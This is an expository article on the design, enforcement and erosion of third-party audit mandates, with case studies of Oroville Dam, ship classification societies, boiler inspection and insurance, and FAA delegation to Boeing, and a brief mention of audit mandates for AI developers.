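# Third-party audit mandates in safety-critical industries: design, enforcement and erosion

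## What an audit mandate consists of and how it can weaken

A third-party audit is a check of a firm's safety or compliance by a body that is neither the firm nor its customer. An audit mandate requires a firm to undergo such a check, either by law or through a condition that the firm cannot in practice refuse, such as an insurer's terms. Mandates apply to ships, boilers, medical devices, chemical plants and dams, and lawmakers have begun to write them for companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A mandate is effective to the extent that its audits find dangers and get them corrected. Erosion is the loss of this effectiveness over time, and it often happens while the audits continue.

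### The reviews of Oroville Dam

Oroville Dam in northern California is the tallest dam in the United States. Its owner, the California Department of Water Resources, operates it under a licence from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most hydropower dams that the federal government does not own. Engineers from outside the department must examine the dam every five years. When FERC proposed revising these reviews in 2020, it explained that they are in addition to inspections by its own staff.

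The duty now rests on the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review, Inspection, and Assessment by Independent Consultant* (2022). The owner proposes a team at least 180 days ahead, and FERC must approve it in writing. The team needs at least one licensed engineer with ten years' experience of dams, and nobody on it may have worked for the owner in the previous two years. The owner gives the team all the information it requires. The team inspects the structure, studies the monitoring data and earlier reports, and writes a signed report that recommends repairs and a reasonable time for each. Within 60 days of filing the report, the owner must send FERC a plan for acting on it. The plan may propose no action if the owner justifies that choice in detail. FERC approves or modifies the plan, and the owner reports progress every year until the work is finished.

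Oroville went through eight such reviews in nearly 45 years, under earlier versions of the rule. On 7 February 2017, water got through cracks and joints in the concrete chute of the main spillway, lifted a section of the slab and eroded the poor rock beneath. Operators limited releases while they dealt with the damage. The lake rose over the emergency spillway for the first time in the dam's history, the hillside below began to erode quickly, and the authorities ordered about 180,000 people to leave. According to the California Water Commission's *DSOD Inspection Reports*, all previous state, federal and independent inspections had concluded that the dam and its spillways were safe to operate.

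FERC asked a panel of six experts what had gone wrong with its programme. In *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes and Recommendations to Improve Effectiveness* (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018), the panel concluded that significant safety issues had gone unaddressed through all eight reports, and that the consultants had treated parts of the job as an update of existing information. The clearest example is the rock under the chute, which reviewers described as competent or excellent, although a geological map from the time of construction showed a wide, deep zone of weathered rock just where the slab later failed. The panel inferred that some or all of the consultants had never gone back to the original geology reports.

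The 2014 review was better. Its consultants noticed that nobody could produce the original stability analyses for the gate structure and the emergency spillway, and they asked for new ones. The department proposed to update its earthquake studies first, FERC agreed, and the new analyses still did not exist in February 2017. They probably would not have prevented the initial failure, because they concerned structures other than the chute, which broke first. Even so, the regulator allowed a correct finding to go unaddressed for more than two years.

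FERC has since tightened the rule. A team must now carry out a deeper assessment every ten years. It must do new calculations where it needs them to verify the old ones, and recommend new analyses where it cannot review the originals. Dams that had already undergone the older kind of review must have their first such assessment by the end of 2038.

### Kinds of check, and who performs them

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, classifies checks by the checker's relation to the product. The maker is the first party and the buyer is the second. NIST's *Learn the Basics* defines a third party as an independent entity with no interest in the transactions between those two. NIST puts government in a separate category because of government's role in regulation.

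The words for the checks themselves overlap in ordinary speech, and whole industries use them loosely. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, set out the definitions of the international standards bodies:

- An inspection is an examination of a design, product, process or installation against requirements, often with a good deal of professional judgement. It generally supports a conclusion only about the items that the inspector examined or the batch they came from.
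- An audit, in the strict sense, is a systematic and documented process of gathering records and other evidence and assessing how far they meet the requirements.
- Certification is the formal statement by a third party, after a check, that a product, system or person meets the standard. A maker's own statement to that effect is a supplier's declaration, which generally serves where the risk is low or where penalties and recalls can deal with offenders.
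- Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent enough to do its work.

In peer review, people who do the same work at other organisations carry out the check. Carnahan and Phelps describe this practice among certifiers and laboratories, whose staff assess one another's organisations, and operators of dangerous plants can do the same. Peers know where to look for problems, but they share the industry's habits and its interest in a good reputation.

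Delegation is a regulator's transfer of its own checking tasks to private persons or firms, sometimes to employees of the firm being checked. In American aviation, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) lets a unit inside a manufacturer perform certification tasks for the Federal Aviation Administration. Such a unit is not a third party, which a definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires to be outside the control or influence of both buyer and seller, because the manufacturer pays the unit's employees and decides on their careers. Legally, a delegate also acts for the regulator, while an outside auditor normally supplies evidence on which the regulator then acts. Both arrangements are meant to have competent people check more work than the regulator's own staff could cover, and the main danger in both is that the person who judges the product depends on the goodwill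 of the company that makes it.

### Why regulators use private auditors

A regulator could avoid much of this by sending its own inspectors. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, sets out the usual case against doing so in its recommendations, *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012). Agencies must oversee more and more firms and products without a matching growth in staff. Private auditors provide staff and expertise that the agency lacks, and can check more often and at lower public cost. They also work abroad, where an American inspector may have no authority. Firms can gain too, since one audit may satisfy regulators in several countries or bring a product to market sooner.

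Part of the agency's saving is shifted to firms, which usually pay the auditor, and the burden falls hardest on small businesses. The agency also has to keep enough capacity to supervise the auditors. ACUS advised agencies to consider the cost of that supervision before choosing third-party audits, and to require more rigour and independence as the danger rises.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes in high-risk industries, most of them American, to work out who should audit advanced AI. Public bodies were more involved where information was sensitive, verification was costly, the risk was uncertain and the possible harm to outsiders was great. In aviation, they help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only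 the auditors. The comparison does not measure how well the audits perform, so it cannot show whether regimes with more public involvement are safer.

### Eight design questions

Two audit mandates can look similar in law but work quite differently. Eight questions cover most of the difference, and nearly all of them can be answered from the American dam rule.

1. Who requires the audit? It may be a legislature, a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, and whoever imposed the duty can usually relax it. For dams it is FERC.
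2. Who selects the auditor? The firm may choose freely, choose subject to approval, or take whomever the regulator assigns. Dam owners propose and FERC approves. ACUS suggested two further safeguards, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a compulsory change of auditor after a set number of audits.
3. Who pays? The dam rule is silent on this. In American programmes generally, ACUS found, the regulated firm contracts with the auditor and pays the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, point to the resulting conflict: an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to shade the report.
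4. What standard applies? An auditor can only certify against what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot: a standard for the cord alone would leave the electrical safety of the heating element unexamined.
5. What access does the auditor have? The dam rule entitles the team to all necessary information, but access to a file is worth little if the file is empty. At Oroville the department had abandoned the failing instruments that measured water pressure under the gate structure in 2003 and had not replaced them.
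6. Who sees the report? Dam owners file it with FERC. The public may get much less, as with the California Department of Water Resources' *Oroville Risk Analysis Part 12D Public Summary* (2021), which condenses a later outside review that found the complex safe for continued operation. ACUS recommended that the public have access to about as much compliance information as it would if the government did the checking.
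7. What follows a bad finding? The answer may be closure, a fine, a repair by a fixed date, or nothing. The dam rule demands a plan within 60 days, but the dates for the work itself are open to negotiation.
8. Who checks the auditor? FERC can refuse a consultant if it has rejected one of that person's reports in the past five years. Hendron and colleagues wanted more, a standing board of experts that would re-examine the reviews of five to ten high-hazard dams each year. Elsewhere the regulator may order a back-check, a second and independent measurement that tests whether the auditor reported truthfully, or it may rely on accreditation. That chain has to stop somewhere: accreditation bodies, as Carnahan and Phelps note, themselves declare that they meet the standard for accreditation bodies.

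### Five routes of erosion

The most visible way to weaken an audit mandate is for lawmakers to repeal or delay it. For example, a parliament might order yearly outside inspections of cable cars from 2030, then move the date to 2035 after operators complain about the cost. Opponents of the change can see it happen and vote against it. The other four ways leave the legal requirement in place.

Under growing delegation, the regulator hands over more and more of its checks until it can no longer judge the people who perform them. For example, a lift inspectorate might let manufacturers' engineers approve door locks, then brakes, then whole lifts, and ten years later employ nobody who can read a brake drawing. Under narrowing scope, the audit continues but covers less of the danger. The auditor of a fireworks factory might stop visiting the drying sheds, for example, because a new checklist covers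 only training records.

Auditor shopping is a firm's choice of the auditor most likely to give a favourable report. For example, a crane operator who fails an inspection might hire a more lenient inspector, pass, and stop using the first one. Auditor shopping doesn't require bribery or lying, because honest auditors differ in strictness and the lenient ones get hired.

Routinisation happens when an audit continues as a paperwork exercise but no longer finds or corrects danger. For instance, a surveyor of storage tanks might copy last year's wall thickness into this year's form because the figure has never changed. Oroville came close to this, and the rules of the time made it easy. An older text of the dam rule, reproduced on the website LegalFix, allowed a consultant to adopt certain analyses from the previous report by reference if conditions, assumptions and available information had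 not changed. This avoids needless work if the earlier analysis was right, but otherwise each new signed report repeats the mistake.

### Capture, comfort and the case for routine checks

One common explanation for erosion is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). A rule may matter enormously to a few firms but only slightly to each member of the public, so the firms organise and lobby while the public does not. Officials also face subtler pressures, since they depend on the firms for information, have similar training to the firms' staff and may hope for a job with them. A captured regulator will tend to grant delays, widen delegation and overlook lax auditors.

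Capture does not explain every case. At Oroville the owner was a public agency, and the Independent Forensic Team (2018) concluded that no one person, group or organisation was mainly to blame. It found that the owner was overconfident about its structures and relied too heavily on its regulators, and that the profession, following accepted practice, did not examine spillways closely enough.

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, explains how audits can weaken even without a self-interested regulator. In "The Audit Society" (1997), he examined the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of public life. Power argues that outsiders can hardly tell a good audit opinion from a poor one unless there is a scandal. Auditors cannot examine everything, so they examine the organisation's own system of control, including its procedures and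 the records these generate. Organisations learn to produce such records. The audit then becomes what Power calls a ritual of verification, which reassures outsiders but gives them little information about the work itself. When an audit fails, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

Oroville's internal safety programme fits this description fairly well. Hendron and colleagues found that the department measured the success of its yearly self-assessments by whether it had met its compliance deadlines, and they judged the programme as a whole to be more about compliance than safety.

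The main reply to Power is that even a routine check leaves records and can deter violations. A plant manager who expects an outsider to open the maintenance log every spring has a reason to do the maintenance, or at least to hesitate before falsifying the log, even in years when the auditor finds nothing. This presumably works only if the manager believes the auditor would notice a problem and report it. Duflo and colleagues found that polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat cut their emissions when an experiment gave their auditors reason to report truthfully, which supports credible audits more than perfunctory ones.

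Written records did help at Oroville, but only after the failure. Because the consultants had described the rock in writing, the panel could compare their descriptions with the construction map and see where the reviews had gone wrong. The panel could use only what somebody had written down and kept, however. Large flows from the drains under the chute had worried engineers as early as 1969, and regular measurements might have exposed the erosion beneath the slab. The department measured the flows only sporadically, and it could not find the records when the panel asked for them.

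## Ship and boiler inspection since the 1760s

### Underwriters and the first ship surveys

Underwriters in eighteenth-century London often insured ships they had never seen, and owners seeking cover had an incentive to overstate a ship's condition. In 1760, customers of Edward Lloyd's coffee house, where shipping people met, formed a society to collect better information about ships. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Our history*, it employed retired sea captains to inspect vessels calling at 16 British ports. The society graded each ship's hull and equipment and printed the grades in a Register Book.

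According to a case study from the University of Oxford, the book's main users were marine insurers, though merchants could consult it too. Many underwriters sat on the society's committee. Subscriptions to the book helped to pay for the surveyors' work, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *18th Century Register Books*. The people who stood to lose money from an inaccurate grade therefore ran the survey and helped to pay for it.

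Inspection did not guarantee accurate grades. The Register Society's inspectors were not necessarily experts and had no clear rules to apply, according to AIM25's archive catalogue entry *Register Society*. Over time, the society stopped letting ships keep the highest class beyond a fixed period, however well their owners maintained them. A new method in 1797 also gave London-built ships a higher grade, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping*. Angry shipowners published a rival register in 1799. Neither register attracted enough subscribers, and with both sides close to bankruptcy, they merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping. Historians cannot follow the dispute closely because most of the society's early administrative papers are lost, reputedly in an 1838 fire (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2025).

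The merged body was a classification society in the modern sense, a private organisation that sets technical rules for ships and surveys ships against them. It published its first rules in 1834, employed 63 surveyors in its first year and had surveyed 15,000 vessels by 1840, according to the University of Glasgow's *Lloyd's Register of Shipping*. The people it checked also came to help fund and govern it. HandyBulk's *Lloyds Register of Shipping*, a page on a shipping trade site, describes income from survey fees and subscriptions, and a governing committee that includes shipowners, shipbuilders and underwriters.

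### The steamboat acts of 1838 and 1852

The United States began with government-appointed inspectors, but its first attempt failed largely because of how it paid them. Steamboat boilers exploded often in the early nineteenth century, and Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, soon after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and the act barred anyone with an interest in making engines or boilers from serving, which made the inspectors independent on paper.

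*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how the act worked in practice. An inspector's only income from the job was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. The act required an inspection every six months but set no criteria for it. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn little about a boiler's strength just by looking at it.

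In 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger steamboats and denied papers to any boat that did not comply. The government now paid the inspectors, who could order changes at any time and who licensed engineers and pilots. They also had to carry out a hydrostatic test every year, filling the boiler with water and pumping it to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or tears instead of exploding.

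Langlois and colleagues calculated the rate of explosions per mile travelled by passengers and crew on the western rivers. The rate fell from about 80 per billion person-miles in 1825 to about 6 in 1851, before the tougher act of 1852. It averaged 8.7 over the eight years to 1852 and 2.3 over the next eight. In their statistical model, the 1838 act had no detectable effect, but the 1852 act had a clear one.

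Several other changes were making boilers safer at the same time. Before about 1850, the pump that fed water to the boiler usually ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, and the metal could overheat at the dock. A separately driven pump solved this. Boilermakers also replaced cast iron with wrought iron in the boiler heads, and researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved several popular theories of why boilers burst. Langlois and colleagues projected from the earlier trend that there would have been 3.7 explosions per billion person-miles by 1860 even without the act. The actual rate was 2.2, so the act seems to have sped up a decline that was already under way. Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the pressure test, but Congress changed how inspectors were paid in the same law, so the act's effect can't settle who should pay them.

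### Insurers as boiler inspectors

A different system developed for factory boilers. The engineer William Fairbairn and a group of manufacturers founded an inspection association in Manchester in 1855, partly to keep government inspectors away. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. The inspectors only gave advice, and the association lost nothing if a boiler they had inspected blew up. Dissatisfaction with this arrangement led to companies that sold inspection and insurance together (Bartrip, *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*).

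The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866. According to Munich Re, which now owns the company, the founders thought insurance would encourage inspection and guarantee its quality. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported that the company had 2,500 boilers in its care by 1869.

Boiler insurers had a financial reason to inspect carefully. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written by Fitch around 1916, describes an early policy that covered a factory's two boilers for $4,000 at $40 a year. One total loss would consume a hundred years of premiums. A missed fault could therefore cost the insurer far more than the inspection, whereas an inspector who relied on the owner's $5 fee lost nothing by passing a bad boiler. Fitch put inspection costs at about half of all premium income and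 warned that cutting them risked a proportionally larger rise in losses. He was a specialist in the business and gave no figures to support that warning. According to counts he reproduced, inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915, of which 22,077 were dangerous.

An insurer weighs the cost of a better inspection against the losses it would have to pay, which can be a small part of the damage. Fitch recalled that about $5,000 per boiler had until recently been considered a proper average amount of cover. Suppose an extra examination costs $10 and lowers the chance of an explosion by one in a thousand. With $5,000 of cover, it saves the insurer $5 on average, so the insurer skips it. If the explosion would destroy $250,000 of property, the same examination prevents $250 of property damage on average, in addition to any deaths or injuries it prevents.

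In Britain, steam users often took out a policy for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and the insurer sometimes thought the risk too small to justify one. Ordinary early boiler policies covered the boiler, machinery and buildings, so they gave the insurer no direct reason to care about workers or neighbours. By Fitch's time, blanket policies also covered the owner's liability for deaths and injuries. New compensation laws had made that liability more expensive, in effect shifting some of the cost of harm to outsiders onto insurers.

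Competition could also weaken insurers' motive to inspect. Hartford had the American market to itself for 17 years, but 13 companies were in it by about 1916. Premium rates had by then fallen from 1 to 1.5 per cent of the sum insured to below 0.5 per cent in some cases. Some of that fall may reflect safer boilers, which cost less to insure. But inspection was an insurer's largest expense, so a company that needed to cut its price would consider cutting it.

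Boiler owners could also refuse to cooperate. Henry Hiller of Britain's National Boiler Insurance Company told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that owners disliked stopping production, so the company often had to accept examining only the outside of a boiler or give up the policy. His chairman knew of boilers that stayed in use after the company refused to insure them, sometimes with disastrous results. Hiller estimated that independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of the country's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. Witnesses suggested that the owners who bought inspection were already the careful ones, which would make inspection look more effective than it was.

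A compulsory scheme could have covered boilers that were not inspected voluntarily, but the private inspection companies lobbied against government inspection. The committee that considered compulsion, chaired by a member of the Manchester association's own committee, recommended against it. The act Parliament eventually passed in 1882 provided only for inquiries after explosions.

### The Brockton explosion and the boiler code

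On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, less than three months after an inspector from Hartford had pronounced it perfectly safe. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in Hartford's magazine, The Locomotive, reports that the boiler dated from 1891 and had been inspected and insured throughout its life. The inspector examined the inside on 28 December 1904 and found no defects. The boiler then stood idle until the factory fired it up on 19 March, the day before the explosion. The blast brought down the part of the building where about 200 people were working, and fire spread through the ruins. In all, 58 people were killed and 117 injured.

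The cause appears to have been a crack in a lap seam, where one curved plate of the shell overlapped the next. Such a crack starts on the hidden surface between the two plates, and until it breaks through or reaches a rivet hole, it does not leak and an inspector cannot see it from either side. Hartford had an interest in arguing that nobody could have found the crack. Two state inspectors and three insurance company inspectors agreed at the inquest that nobody could have, although they too had reason to defend their profession's methods. The district attorney found no evidence of criminal responsibility and said that the moral responsibility lay with whoever had devised this type of boiler.

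If the witnesses were right, more frequent inspections of the same kind would probably not have saved the factory, because its boiler needed a different seam. An insurer could refuse to cover the old design but could not ban it.

Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907 to regulate how makers built boilers as well as how owners ran them. Other states followed with their own rules, so a boiler legal in one state might be illegal in another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) therefore began work on a common code, an idea it dates to 1911. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* attributes the private sector's role to the federal government's reluctance to regulate industry. Volunteer engineers wrote the code, and the first edition is dated 1914. It required makers of larger boilers to set the shell plates edge to edge and cover the joint with riveted straps, which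 removed the overlap that had hidden the Brockton crack.

A professional society cannot make law, so the code became binding only where states and cities adopted it. Chief inspectors from these states and cities founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors in 1919 to apply the code uniformly. The National Board sets examinations for inspectors and keeps a register of boilers, which lets one state trust an inspection done in another.

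### An authorised boiler inspection

An authorised inspector today works for an inspection agency, usually an insurance company or a government body, and holds a commission from the National Board. The boiler maker cannot use its own employee. It does, however, sign a contract with the agency and pay for its services. The check runs roughly as follows:

1. The maker demonstrates a written quality-control system and obtains ASME's permission to build under the code.
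2. The inspector reviews the design documents, compares the steel with its test certificates and confirms that the welders have passed the required tests.
3. The inspector examines the work at agreed stages and reviews the X-ray or other test results for the welds.
4. The maker carries out a hydrostatic test while the inspector watches. For a power boiler the usual pressure is one and a half times the maximum working pressure, the same multiple that Congress chose in 1852.
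5. If the boiler passes, the maker and the inspector sign a data report and the maker applies the code stamp. If it fails, the maker must repair and retest it. A boiler without the signature gets no stamp, and a state that has adopted the code will not normally allow its installation.
6. Once the boiler is in use, an inspector from its insurer, or from the state if it has no insurance, returns at intervals that state law sets, commonly a year for high-pressure boilers. The owner shuts the boiler down and opens it. The inspector looks for corrosion, cracks, bulges and scale, and on another visit checks the safety valves, gauges and low-water controls in operation.
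7. The inspector reports to the state, which issues or renews the operating certificate. If the boiler is dangerous, the state can prohibit its use, and the insurer can suspend cover immediately. If it explodes anyway, the insurer pays up to the policy limit.

The certificate gives inspectors the power that Hiller's lacked, because an owner who loses the insurer is no longer free to keep running the boiler. But the inspection agency has a weaker financial motive in the factory where the boiler is made. It may never insure that boiler, so by passing a bad one it mainly risks its accreditation, its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. Nuclear operators later linked insurance to the results of peer reviews.

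### Explosions and deaths over time

Deaths from boiler explosions have fallen greatly, but the available counts differ in coverage. In the United States, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) took its figures from Hartford's records. The modern count in ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* comes from the National Board and covers boiler and pressure vessel accidents across North America.

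| Place and period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, land boilers, 1860–69 | 48 | 71 | Bartrip |
| Britain, land boilers, 1882–85 | 39 | 31 | Bartrip |
| United States, 1880 | 170 | 259 | Scientific American |
| North America, ten years from 1992 | no comparable count | just under 13 | ACHR News |

The older totals are uncertain. ASME gives 159 American explosions for 1880, while Hartford counted 170, and many accidents probably went unrecorded. Modern totals can look far worse because they include failures that were far from catastrophic, as does the count of 2,087 "incidents" for 1996 in the National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997).

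British deaths from boiler explosions began to fall around 1870, when boiler use was growing quickly and most boilers still had no independent inspection. Bartrip suggests several causes besides private inspection. Mild steel replaced wrought iron, makers drilled rivet holes and riveted by machine, doctors saved more of the injured, and employers became liable for more accidents. In the twentieth century, electric motors replaced many factory steam engines, and automatic controls took over some of the work that a tired or careless attendant might get wrong.

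American railway locomotives offer more direct evidence for inspection. Fitch noted that they were mostly uninsured and had exploded very often. A few years before he wrote, a federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, had made their design, construction and inspection subject to its approval. Statistics for the most recent year or two seemed to show noticeably fewer explosions, though inspection alone may not explain the drop. The National Board argues that its members' inspections prevent accidents because they find far more violations than there are incidents. This is weak evidence, since most violations might never have caused an accident. The Board also lists low water, operator error and poor maintenance as the leading causes of accidents, and these include mistakes that can happen the day after an inspector leaves.

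### The shipowner as customer

Ship classification moved further from the insurer's motive, because the shipowner now chooses the classification society, pays its fees and can transfer the ship to another. Owners can still hardly trade without a class certificate, since insurers, ports and the countries where ships are registered expect one. More than 50 organisations offer classification, but the twelve members of their main association, the International Association of Classification Societies, set the standards for over 90 per cent of the world's cargo tonnage. Most owners who change societies therefore stay within a fairly small group.

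Many flag states, the countries where ships are registered, also authorize classification societies to issue the safety certificates that international conventions require. The same surveyor may then inspect a ship both for the owner's private certificate and on behalf of a government. A society that insists on expensive repairs risks losing the owner's fees for both jobs, and often for the rest of the fleet. If it passes a weak ship that then sinks, insurers, the crew and coastal communities bear most of the loss.

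The *Erika*, a Maltese-registered tanker, broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999, spilling more than 10,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil and polluting about 400 kilometres of coast. The year before, its owner had moved it from the French classification society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA, which issued its class certificate and, on Malta's behalf, its safety certificates. Both societies belonged to the International Association of Classification Societies, but this did not prevent the move or ensure that the ship was sound afterwards.

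The *Prestige*, a Bahamian-registered tanker certified by the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), suffered hull damage in a storm off Galicia on 13 November 2002. Spain refused the ship shelter, and it broke up and sank six days later. The refusal makes it harder to say how much of the disaster a surveyor could have prevented, but the *Prestige* was the second old tanker with a valid certificate to pollute European coasts within three years.

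### Whether a society pays for a bad survey

Courts could have restored some of the lost incentive by making societies pay when a careless survey caused damage, but they have mostly been reluctant to do so. In *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), a US appeals court rejected a shipowner's claim for $264 million against a society that had charged $85,000. The court took the gap as strong evidence that the parties had not intended the society to bear such a loss. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), Britain's House of Lords rejected a claim by cargo owners who had not hired the society. A surveyor had let a damaged ship continue after temporary repairs, and it sank within days. The judges held that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care, partly because the law already divided such losses between them and shipowners, and another liable party would mean another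 layer of insurance.

The argument has some force, because a society that had to insure against the full cost of every casualty would charge much more and might refuse the old ships that most need an honest survey. But if liability is close to zero, the surveyor depends on professional standards and reputation to resist pressure from a shipowner who can switch to another society.

French courts were stricter in the *Erika* case. In January 2008 a Paris criminal court convicted RINA, the oil company Total, and the ship's owner and manager of causing pollution. It found that RINA had been careless in renewing the ship's certificates and fined it €375,000. It also ordered the defendants to pay €192 million in damages. RINA argued that it shared Malta's immunity from foreign courts, but the higher courts ruled that it had waived any immunity by taking part in the proceedings without claiming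 it. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012.

Spain sued ABS in New York over the *Prestige* and lost on appeal in 2012. The appeals court found too little evidence that ABS had been reckless, and left open whether a society owes any duty to a coastal state. Relatives and survivors of a 2006 Egyptian ferry disaster that killed more than 1,000 people sued RINA in Genoa. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a society's work for a flag state does not normally give it immunity there. The ruling made it easier for victims to bring claims, but did not decide whether RINA was at fault. Courts have faced a similar dispute over notified bodies, the organisations that certify medical devices in Europe.

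### European supervision of the societies

In 1994, five years before the *Erika* sank, the EU set common criteria for the societies that work for its member states. It tightened them in 2001 and again in 2009 with *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009*. The regulation lets member states delegate ship surveys only to societies that the European Commission has recognised. Shipowners and shipbuilders may not control a recognised society, and it may not depend substantially on one company for its revenue. The Commission reassesses each society at least every two years, with technical help from the European Maritime Safety Agency. The Commission can fine a society up to 5 per cent of its average turnover from the work that the regulation covers, or withdraw its recognition.

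The regulation also makes it harder to escape a strict surveyor. When a ship changes societies, the old society must give the new one the ship's complete history, including overdue surveys and repairs. The new society may issue certificates only after the owner has dealt with the overdue work. If a court holds a member state liable for an accident because of a society's gross negligence, a related directive requires that the state be able to recover money from the society. For ordinary negligence or recklessness, the agreement between the state and the society may cap the recovery, but at no less than €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage.

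Under these rules, the owner still chooses and pays the society, but a public body supervises the society and the owner gains less by switching to another one. The rules' separate effect on pollution is hard to measure because, after the two sinkings, the EU also sped up the phase-out of single-hulled tankers, which have only one layer of steel between the oil and the sea.

The 2009 regulation remains the basis of the system. More recent legislation focuses on the governments that rely on the societies and on ships that repeatedly fail port inspections. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/3100* (2024) revises the duties of flag states, and member states must put it into national law by 6 July 2027 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/3100*, 2024). Under the Commission's proposal on port inspections, a ship banned from EU ports for a third time could return only after 24 months and with certificates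 from an EU-recognised society (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2023)271*, 2023).

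## Aviation since 1927 and the delegation of certification to manufacturers

The US government delegates much of the work of approving an airliner to employees of the company that builds it, whereas governments that delegate ship surveys give the work to a separate organisation. Investigations prompted by two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, documented the American system in unusual detail.

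### Three certificates

An airliner needs three kinds of certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). A type certificate approves the design, after a review of the engineering data and a series of tests. A production certificate allows the manufacturer to build aircraft to that design, after a review of its factory and quality controls. An airworthiness certificate confirms, at the end of assembly, that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The MAX crashes raised questions about the type certificate because they arose from a fault in the design, whereas a missing bolt is a fault in one aircraft that the production system or the final airworthiness check ought to catch.

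A manufacturer that changes an existing design can apply for an amended type certificate, which avoids a review of the whole aircraft. The 737 received its first type certificate in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth design derived from it. The FAA did not require a completely new certification for any of them.

The manufacturer must show that it complies with the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The FAA can delegate this finding to the manufacturer's employees. For example, one Boeing engineer might calculate that a bracket will bear the required load. Another Boeing employee, acting for the FAA, would check the calculation and sign a finding that the bracket complies. The FAA can review the finding or rely on the signature. It can also reverse a delegate's decision, and it remains responsible for the certificate.

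### Designees before 2009

The government delegated work to designees, private persons who act on its behalf, before Congress created the FAA in 1958. According to an FAA chronology, the first designees were fifty doctors appointed as medical examiners in 1927. The first designated engineering representatives, manufacturing inspectors and pilot examiners followed in 1940. In 1950 Congress clarified the law on appointing designees, partly because the government needed private expertise to keep up with a growing industry.

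The government began delegating to whole organisations in 1956, when it authorised the first aircraft manufacturer to act for it. In 1965 it extended this to companies that alter aircraft, and in 1978 to repair companies. It also widened the tasks of the individual manufacturing inspectors in 1969 and 1979. Each time, officials argued that designees would serve the public faster than government staff and reduce the government's costs. They later added that delegation would improve safety, because it would free FAA staff for other work.

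Members of Congress were worried about delegation as early as 1973, when Congressman Jack Brooks said at a hearing that "the regulated are regulating themselves" and that such a system needed exceptionally critical oversight. The FAA's administrator replied that Congress had recognised the practical need for private expertise. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, said that the problems his agency had seen were mostly isolated and generally concerned how the FAA ran the programme, not delegation itself. A government committee defended delegation on similar grounds after the MAX crashes.

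The current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), began as a recommendation from an industry advisory committee in 1998. The FAA adopted it as a rule in October 2005. In 2009 the agency appointed the first organisations under ODA and ended the three older programmes for manufacturers, alteration companies and repair companies. ODA let the FAA delegate more kinds of task and let more organisations apply.

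### Who appoints the representatives, and to whom they report

Under the older system, the FAA appointed each engineering representative individually. Some were independent consultants and others worked for manufacturers, but each dealt regularly with a named person at the FAA who supervised the delegated work. Under ODA, the FAA authorises the company, and an experienced company could appoint its own representatives with minimal FAA involvement. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 people, whom it called authorised representatives. According to the report, they communicated with the FAA's technical experts through Boeing managers and advisers, who passed on the information they thought the experts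 needed.

The FAA wanted this partly so that fewer questions would reach its engineers. But representatives now had to take concerns first to people whose employer wanted the aircraft certified. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities, examined the arrangement. It found that representatives could contact the FAA's Boeing office only on technical matters, to understand an agreed method of showing compliance. The panel concluded that Boeing's internal procedures prevented representatives from communicating concerns freely.

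Boeing's representatives who were employees already depended on the company for their pay under the older system. ODA weakened two partial safeguards against that dependence: the FAA's selection of representatives and their direct reporting to an FAA supervisor.

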